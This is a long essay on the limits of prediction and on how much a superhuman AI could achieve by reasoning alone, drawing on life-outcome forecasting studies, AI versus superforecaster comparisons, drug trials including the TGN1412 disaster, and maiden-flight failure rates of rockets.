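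A better survey could have captured what happened to Lola and Hennessey, so those errors are irreducible only for someone limited to this survey's data. But the interviews revealed no short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children. The facts that mattered were often peculiar to one family, such as a landlord building a home gym for a tenant's son.

Asking more questions also makes learning harder, because it leaves fewer children with similar records to learn from. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. If an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and rule out interactions among more than two, an algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

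A more intelligent analyst could make up for the shortage of cases by knowing in advance which variables matter. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows this about people's lives, and they doubt that anyone ever will.

The interviews cannot show how much of the total error each cause explains. Some children lose a parent and keep up their grades. After a surprising outcome, researchers can usually find an event that seems to explain it. Lundberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview.

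### Larger datasets and newer methods

When the contest's results came out, Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, suggested that the data might be too limited for machine learning to perform at its best, and called for tests on larger datasets. Of two studies from autumn 2026, one predicted many more outcomes than the contest did, and the other used data on many more people.

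Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, returned to the American families and tried to predict 484 facts about them when the child was 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A model using only the most informative variable typically had an R² just 0.01 lower.

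A few outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9, relative to other children that age, predicted height just as well as the more elaborate model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods and left open whether newer ones would do better.

The second study used records on nearly everyone in the Netherlands. In 2024, its organisers asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using only data from before 2021. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In one version of the task, researchers had government registers on about 6 million people, covering income, education, housing and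 family ties. In the other, they had a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

The study scores predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and is usually right when it predicts one. The best model trained on the registers scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. A language model further trained on written-out life histories scored 0.57. More data would have helped little, because accuracy had almost stopped improving once the training data included about 100,000 people.

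The best model trained on the small survey had an F1 score of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model still did at least as well after Sivak and colleagues corrected for this. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether and when they wanted a child. A model using only that answer scored 0.64.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score a model could reach, given the role of chance. They simulated a population in which age, having a partner and wanting a child fully determined people's plans, but luck determined how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given all the information about these simulated people except their luck scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births result from failed contraception.

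The real models fell well short of that ceiling, so biological luck does not explain most of their errors. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out chance in other parts of life, such as losing a job or meeting a partner, though better medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. A superhuman AI could improve somewhat on these scores, but the results suggest it would gain more from asking people about their plans than from analysing the registers more cleverly.

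### AI systems against expert forecasters

Forecasts of world events have improved much faster. Researchers usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting contests. They often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

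ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so an AI system cannot have memorised the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Software generates the others from databases of statistics on subjects such as the economy and conflict. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the leading language model's score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 (lower is better) in the year to October 2025, when it was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters' score. At that rate, AI would match them in November 2026.

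AI appears to have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system, which searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. That spring, the best AI had still been well behind on those questions, scoring 0.059 to the superforecasters' 0.039 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

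Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. Its *Not So Fast* emphasises that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

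A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem, because people and AI systems answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of leading AI systems into another. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

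Both tests show AI catching up quickly, with no sign that progress slowed as it approached the experts' level, but neither yet shows it clearly ahead. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters would have done better by copying that price, and none of the 527 demonstrably beat it.

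### How much of the remaining error is irreducible?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that most of the error good forecasters still make is irreducible, so a more intelligent forecaster could remove little of it.

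The scores so far fit this prediction, but they would look the same if AI were merely passing through the human level on its way to a much higher one. The Brier score can't settle the matter alone. If p is the best probability that anyone could give using the available information, and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Forecasters can therefore be ten percentage points off and still expect a score close to the minimum.

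The score also does not show the minimum achievable error. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, they might really be matters of chance, or the forecaster might be overlooking a fact that would have settled each one. The forecaster's record would be the same in both cases. Sivak and colleagues could estimate a ceiling on how predictable births are from what doctors know about conception, but there is no similar body of knowledge about wars and elections. There would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim if successive AI systems improved at other tasks for several years but stayed level with the best human teams at forecasting.

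Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016 argued more broadly that unpredictability limits the value of intelligence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises their argument. The further ahead a planner looks, the more possibilities it must consider and the more its errors accumulate, as in weather forecasts. Each extra step takes exponentially more computation and data. Beyond some point, the argument goes, more intelligence is of little use because the planner cannot foresee the results of its decisions.

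Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from reaching them. An early draft cites superforecasters as evidence. In a large forecasting contest, their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead, and they outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Before that contest, the analysts' accuracy might have seemed the best possible.

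This reply works well against anyone who infers a limit from the performance of today's experts, but it is weaker for events decades away. The same draft quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No analyst in 1870 could have known the answer, and superforecasters' success at predicting events a few months ahead is not evidence that one could have.

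Even if little avoidable error remains, removing it could be valuable. For example, someone offered 1,000 independent bets at even odds, each with a 55% chance of winning, has no reason to take them if they think the bets are fair coin tosses. Someone who knows the true chance has a Brier score only 0.0025 better, but can take all the bets and be more than 99.9% certain of finishing ahead. This advantage comes from repetition, so a leader deciding once whether to go to war would gain much less from knowing that the chance of victory was 55% rather than 50%.

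### When a forecast changes the outcome

Predicting what people will do differs from predicting hurricanes because people can respond to the forecast. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a school learns that a pupil is likely to drop out and provides a tutor.

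Sometimes even a superhuman forecaster that knows how people will respond to its forecast cannot publish an accurate one. Suppose a health agency acts whenever the published chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and that its action cuts the true chance from 80% to 10%. Any published number above 50% is too high, because the agency acts and the chance falls to 10%. Any other number is too low, because the agency does nothing and the chance stays at 80%.

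The forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing two probabilities of an outbreak, one if the agency acts and one if it does not. The agency needs both anyway to decide whether acting is worthwhile. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus less on how accurate predictions are and more on whether using them leads to better outcomes. By that standard, a warning of an 80% chance of an outbreak succeeds if it leads the agency to prevent the outbreak, even though it worsens the forecaster's Brier score.

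## New medicines: why candidates must be tried in living bodies

Drug researchers test a new compound on isolated proteins, then on cells and animals, and finally on people. Most compounds fail along the way, often after years of work. A superhuman AI could save much of that time, depending on how many of the results it could predict without experiments.

### How much a mind can learn from a few observations

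*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a short story to make the case for reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that people read as ones and zeros. The pattern stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits. After years of work, scientists theorize that the digits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and they use the differences to start working out how the objects move. Much later, people learn that the senders are slow and not very bright, and outwit them in what seems to the senders like three days.

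Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims in the story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, but human scientists come nowhere near it. Each binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, ten binary digits can single out one possibility from 1,024, and four million can single out one from a set whose size is a number with more than a million decimal digits.

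A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the frames contain very little information about gravity. Two apples falling side by side speed up at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an error that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on the apples billions of times harder than they pull on each other.

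Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's theory needs an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so an observer who prefers simple explanations would rank it low. More frames of the same scene would add little. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance and shield it from moving air. titotal concludes that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, but would still have needed the experiments.

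The two positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that it would think the theory likely. A powerful mind might well list the true theory among its candidates after three frames. To choose between the candidates, it would need an observation for which they predict different results, and someone would have to make that observation if nobody had already.

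Reasoning alone should achieve less in medicine than in physics. The law of gravity fits on one line, so a mind that tries simple theories first has some chance of guessing it. But a human body contains countless details that could easily have evolved differently, such as which cells carry which receptors, and a mind couldn't work these out by favoring simple theories.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

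In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks what would hold back an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more doesn't help if there are too few planes. The essay lists five limits. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. The data may not exist. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle. Laws and ethics rule out some actions, such as dangerous experiments on people. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible.

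Amodei still expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. In this forecast, AI designs experiments and directs people or robots to carry them out, so it can produce new data as well as analyse old data. He also argues that biology depends heavily on a few inventions that cleverer researchers could have made sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Yet Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.

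Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs help only a little. If half of patients recover without a drug and 55% recover with it, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the drug raises recovery to 80%, they need only 36 in each group. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and quicker.

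A superhuman AI would still have to wait for the body to respond. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers then enrolled about 30,000 people in the main trial, gave them two doses four weeks apart, and had to wait until enough of them had caught the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, and hopes better laboratory models will reduce the need for repeated trials. For a drug against ageing, researchers would want an early sign in the blood that predicts the effect decades later. But they could confirm that the sign is reliable only by following people long enough to see what happens to them.

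### Designing proteins and predicting cells

AI has sped up the search for promising molecules. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose language models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body, so the researchers had GPT-6.2 design small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the designs to test.

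A partner company made 322 of these proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%. GPT-6.2 succeeded far more often when it modified proteins that already worked. After it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

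Anthropic had published a similar test in August. Its Claude models chose and ran the specialised design tools themselves, and two outside laboratories tested the results. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) stresses how much of this came from existing tools and from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) on how to run a design campaign. The two companies used different targets and methods, so their success rates do not show which model is better.

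An 11% success rate is very useful when a laboratory can make many designs and discard the failures. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that made 20 would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. Binding is only an early step, since a protein that sticks to its target may still break down in the blood, stick to other things, or have no effect on the disease.

Predicting what happens inside a cell is harder. Some AI models learn from measurements of which genes are active in millions of cells, and researchers hope to use them to simulate genetic changes. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of such models, describes how researchers used one called Geneformer to simulate deleting genes. It identified possible targets for treating a disease of the heart muscle, and later experiments supported those targets.

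In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders systematically tested several of these models on cells in which researchers had switched on two genes at once. They compared the models with a rule that combines the effects of switching on each gene separately. If switching on either gene doubles the activity of a third, the rule predicts that switching on both will quadruple it. None of the models predicted the results better than this rule, even though it ignores interactions between genes.

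Models can also improve on computer benchmarks without becoming more useful. When describing an earlier protein model, OpenAI warned that such tests are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether gains carry over to the real world. Testing many more genetic changes in the laboratory could improve the cell models, and an AI could choose the most informative changes to test, but the cells would still need time to grow and react.

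### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Drug developers test a candidate on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third. At these rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

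*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) was the first attempt to count how often drugs from AI-focused companies succeeded in trials. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, or 88%. According to HT World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), the average for other drugs is 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, the first phase to test whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the industry's usual rate.

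These samples are small, so four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 advantage is better supported but depends on the baseline used. If each drug had the FDA's 70% chance of passing, 21 or more out of 24 would still pass about 4% of the time. The companies may also have chosen easier targets. If the advantage is real, it suggests that AI is good at finding molecules that people can tolerate. On the FDA's figures, raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 88% without changing the later ones would increase the number of drugs that pass all three phases from about 6 in 100 to 8.

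Later evidence is consistent with this. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, quotes a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* that found AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. The company Verge Genomics had used AI to find the drug's target. As of November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in early 2027, though its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

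The *Nature Medicine* paper was about rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule, and says it took about 30 months to get from the start of the search to the first human trial, much faster than usual. Getting from that trial to results from the first trial in patients took longer, from around the start of 2022 to 2025. In the patient trial, 71 people received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung function improved at the highest dose, but the trial was too small to establish whether patients live longer.

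### TGN1412: six volunteers in London

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero. The company hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Within about 90 minutes all six had headaches, fever and pain, and by the next day they were in intensive care with failing organs. Their immune cells had released a flood of cytokines, the chemical signals that cause inflammation. All six survived, but one lost his toes and the tips of several fingers.

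TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally responds only if it also recognises something foreign, but this antibody could activate T cells without that. TGN1412 does not bind to the rat version of CD28, but a counterpart antibody does, and in rats it mainly stimulated the T cells that calm the immune system. TeGenero hoped that TGN1412 would do the same in people.

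TeGenero derived the starting dose from tests on macaque monkeys, which had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Small animals usually need more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so a standard formula divides the monkey dose by 3.1, giving about 16 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing again by the usual safety factor of 10 gives 1.6. The company was much more cautious than the rules of the time required and chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the dose that had not harmed the monkeys.

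The margin looked large only because it compared doses. The fraction of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are full. At the dose the men received, C was about ten times K, so TGN1412 would have occupied 10/11, or 91%, of the CD28 receptors it could reach. In the monkeys C was some 500 times higher, and nearly every receptor was full. Cutting the dose by a factor of 500 had therefore reduced occupancy only from almost 100% to about 91%.

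The monkeys were unharmed at that occupancy because of an unnoticed difference between the species. Macaques had looked like a good model because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds is the same in them as in people. But in 2010, scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported that effector memory T cells lose their CD28 in macaques and keep it in people. These cells release large amounts of cytokines when activated. The antibody could not bind to the monkeys' memory cells, so even a far higher dose might not have revealed the danger. A safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but it gives little protection when the monkeys lack the response altogether.

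All six men fell ill, as one would expect if the mistake was about biology that people share. If the drug harmed only people with some rare trait, most of the men would probably have stayed well.

The staff had also started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the whole group, including two volunteers who received a placebo, took little more than an hour. The first man's symptoms were a clear warning, but by the time they began, all or nearly all of the other five men had received the drug. If the staff had waited a day after the first infusion, one man would have been injured instead of six.

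### The rules that followed

The British government set up an expert group under the medical scientist Gordon Duff, and European regulators issued new guidance in 2007. Under the guidance, companies testing high-risk drugs must estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using tests on human cells and calculations of what share of receptors a dose would occupy. They must also estimate a safe dose from animal tests, as before, and start with the lower of the two. About one-ninetieth of the TGN1412 dose the men received would have been enough to occupy 10% of the receptors.

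Under the guidance, researchers also give the drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next. How long they should wait depends on the drug, and a single volunteer is likely to reveal only common reactions. If a drug harms one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of being unharmed.

A trial in the French city of Rennes exposed another gap in January 2016. More than 80 people had already taken the painkiller BIA 10-2474 without serious harm. Six men then took 50 milligrams a day, which gave them a larger total amount than anyone before them. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day, and the staff gave the others a sixth dose the next morning, before learning how serious his condition was. He died, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. Testing a single dose on one volunteer first could not have revealed this danger, because it appeared only after several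 days. European regulators revised their guidance in 2017 to cover repeated doses and to require clear rules for stopping a trial.

### Which errors were avoidable

Spacing out the London infusions would have required no new science. Getting the starting dose right was nearly as easy, because the receptor calculation takes a few lines and uses figures that the company could have obtained. Doctors had also known since the 1980s that muromonab, another antibody that activates T cells, can trigger cytokine release at the first dose. A superhuman AI reviewing the plan would very probably have objected to both the dose and the timing, and a careful human reviewer might have too.

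The difference between the species is a less clear case. Reasoning alone could not have revealed it, but laboratories in 2006 could already measure CD28 on monkeys' memory cells. They lacked a reason to look. A more capable reasoner might have found the difference by listing the ways tests on monkeys could mislead and having each one checked.

Tests on human cells could also mislead. When the institute's scientists later mixed dissolved TGN1412 with human white blood cells, little happened. The cells released cytokines only when the scientists fixed the antibody to a surface. Someone who had run only the dissolved test beforehand would have become more confident that the drug was safe, when it was in fact dangerous.

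Even after researchers understood the cause, nobody could calculate the dose at which TGN1412 would calm a person's immune system without inflaming it. Another company, TheraMAB, renamed the antibody TAB08 and tested it in healthy volunteers, starting at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the London dose, and rising in steps to 7 micrograms per kilogram. The volunteers had no surge of cytokines, and at the higher doses their blood showed a rise in interleukin-10, a signal that dampens inflammation. The calming effect TeGenero had hoped for did occur in people, at doses well below the starting dose it had considered cautious.

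## First flights of new rockets: how often expert designs fail

Rocket engineers understand their machines much better than drug developers understand the human body. They know the laws of motion, choose every material and can test most parts on the ground. Even so, nearly half of the new rockets introduced since 2010 have failed on their first flight.

### The record since 2010

*ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), an article from Seradata, a company that keeps a database of space launches, lists the early flights of these rockets. By March 2025, 18 of 40 first flights had failed (45%), as had 7 of 26 second flights (27%) and 1 of 18 third flights (6%). The failures include the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6, even though it reached orbit and released satellites before its upper stage failed to complete a final manoeuvre.

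These percentages overstate how fast rockets improve, because a rocket appears in the later columns only if it flew again. For example, the American company ABL raised over $500 million, lost its first rocket in 2023 and switched to missiles the next year, according to a survey of small rockets by Kulu (2025). Seradata lists a third flight for only three of the seven rockets that failed on their second. The numbers are also small, so one failure in 18 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 27%.

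Among the rockets with a second flight in the table, 5 of the 13 that failed on their first flight failed again on their second, compared with 2 of the 13 that first succeeded. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a first failure can reflect wider weaknesses as well as a single fixable fault.

Spectrum, a rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, prompted the article. About 21 seconds into its flight in March 2025, it began swivelling its engines too far as it steered. The safety system shut the engines down and the rocket fell into the sea. Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success", which Seradata found unconvincing, but the company got 30 seconds of data that no ground test could have provided. Spectrum reached orbit in September 2026.

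Other new rockets have flown since the table appeared. Seradata's *Gilmour Space's Eris rocket succumbs to the curse of maiden flights* (2025) describes how Australia's Eris lost thrust just after clearing the pad, apparently because its engines failed one after another. South Korea's HANBIT-Nano failed after 33 seconds. China's Zhuque-3 and India's Vikram-1 reached orbit on their first attempts. By a rough count, about a dozen new rockets made first flights between April 2025 and early December 2026, and about a third failed. If the true failure rate were still 45%, there would be a 30% chance of four or fewer failures in twelve flights, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

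First flights went about as badly in earlier decades. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, counted the first orbital attempt of each family of rockets since Sputnik and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%. Today's far better computers may still have helped, since governments built most of the earlier rockets, while many recent ones came from start-ups with much less money and experience.

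### Experience and novelty

Experienced builders can have a much lower failure rate. In the NASA study *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) looked at American rockets launched since 1980 by developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Of 151 first and second flights, 15 failed, or about 10%.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as new. Cross and Vesely included any rocket with a significant modification, such as a new engine or a different set of boosters, so their list contains more than two dozen versions of the Delta rocket. The Space Review's *First flight facts* counted only rockets that were not directly derived from an existing one. Between 1980 and March 2002, 14 of 29 such rockets failed on their first flight. Rockets from experienced companies failed 33% of the time, and those from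 newcomers failed 73% of the time.

These figures suggest that novelty and inexperience both make failure much more likely. Experienced developers failed about three times as often with a truly new rocket as Cross and Vesely's developers did with a mixture of new and modified ones, although the two studies cover different years and countries. Newcomers failed about twice as often as experienced developers with equally new rockets. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets, according to Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, but its larger Falcon 9 succeeded on its first flight.

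Since 2010, Japan's H3 and India's SSLV have both failed on their first flights, despite coming from national programmes with decades of launches behind them. It is also unclear how much of the experienced companies' advantage comes from skill, since they tend to have more money, staff and test equipment as well. During the race to the Moon, American engineers fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before launch, and the rocket succeeded on its first flight. Soviet engineers had no stand on which to fire the complete first stage of the rival N-1, which failed on its first four flights.

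Cross and Vesely also estimated the risk for a hypothetical new rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel boosters. They took the failure rate of each type of part on past first and second flights, such as 2% for an upper-stage engine, and calculated the chance that every part would work. The result was a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. After ten successful flights in a row, their estimate falls to 1.3%. Their estimates for the flights in between closely follow the formula

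0.147 / (n + 1.1)

where n is the number of flights so far, all successful. Statisticians get a formula like this if they give the historical record about as much weight as one flight of the new rocket. A single success therefore cuts the estimated risk almost in half, from 13.4% to 7.0%. The fall to 1.3% is the result of this calculation, not a failure rate that anyone observed, and it applies only if nothing goes wrong in the first ten flights.

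### Why engineers' predictions were too low

Engineers often estimate the risk of a new system by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the combinations of component failures that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each, and add them up. Cross and Vesely explain that such assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after years of flights have exposed the worst faults. The assessments leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes. A rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as on a flight once it is mature.

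The method also tends to miss interactions that nobody designed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the two Space Shuttle disasters as examples. In 1986, hot gas leaking past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In 2003, foam that broke off Columbia's tank punctured the edge of a wing, and hot gas entered the hole when the Shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Testing the boosters, tank and wing separately would be unlikely to reveal such dangers. Testing the complete vehicle in flight conditions could, but such tests are too expensive to repeat often enough to show that an accident is rare.

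When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Pearlman (2011), citing a newspaper report, writes that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. One early analysis gave a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Another, based on the record of earlier solid-fuel boosters, gave 1 in 35.

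*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* traces the overconfidence to the Moon programme. NASA tried mathematical risk analysis for Apollo but dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic. It then designed the Shuttle without such analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a modern risk model and the lessons of 30 years of flights to recalculate the danger at different points in the Shuttle's history. It estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight, a figure that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. The newspaper report gave the chance as 1 in 9.

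The flight record is a rough check on these numbers. NASA completed 24 shuttle missions before it lost Challenger on the 25th. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe missions would have been only 12%, so either the early crews were fairly lucky or the recalculated figure is somewhat too high. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is about even at a risk of 1 in 35, and 22% at 1 in 100. We can't tell from the record which of these three estimates was best. But at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, so that figure was almost certainly much too low.

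To estimate how much of the danger a careful analyst could have foreseen, Benjamin and colleagues took the lessons of the two disasters out of the modern model. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what this reduced model predicted. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, as the newspaper reported, a thorough assessment at the time would have given about 1 in 50. NASA therefore already had the knowledge to avoid most of its managers' error.

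Some of the remaining fivefold error may also have been avoidable. Engineers had found damaged seals and evidence of foam strikes on earlier Shuttle flights, so a more capable analyst might have recognised the danger before anyone died.

### What a successful flight shows

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mainly after NASA learned from the two disasters what to fix, and by the end of the programme it was nearly ten times lower than at the start. Cross and Vesely's formula would have put the risk at about 1 in 75 after the first ten successes, when by Hamlin's analysis it was still close to 1 in 10. A successful flight is evidence that a rocket is safe, but it doesn't repair a hidden flaw or necessarily reveal it to engineers.

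Changes to a vehicle can also introduce new dangers. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of failure for several older rockets typically halved after about 40 flights, a much slower improvement than in Cross and Vesely's calculation. The American Delta rocket started with an advantage because its engineers based it on the Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

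Rockets that begin well can still fail later. Vulcan, built by the experienced American company United Launch Alliance, succeeded on its first two flights. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026) reports that a Vulcan carrying 40 internet satellites was lost in November 2026, the company's first outright failure with any rocket. Firefly's Alpha rocket failed on its sixth flight because of what Seradata calls a strange heating effect.

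### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

First-of-a-kind chemical plants also tend to produce less than their designers expect. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers 44 plants in North America, most of which used some new technology. Companies usually assume that a plant will produce at least 85% of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 were below that level in the second half of their first year, and nearly a quarter produced half their design capacity or less.

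Merrow and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted these results well:

output = 86 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 18S − 4.1W

Output is a percentage of the designed amount. N is the number of process steps that use technology new to commercial plants. B is the percentage of the heat and material flow equations that engineers based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. S is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 if it handles liquids or gases. W is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble engineers had with waste during development.

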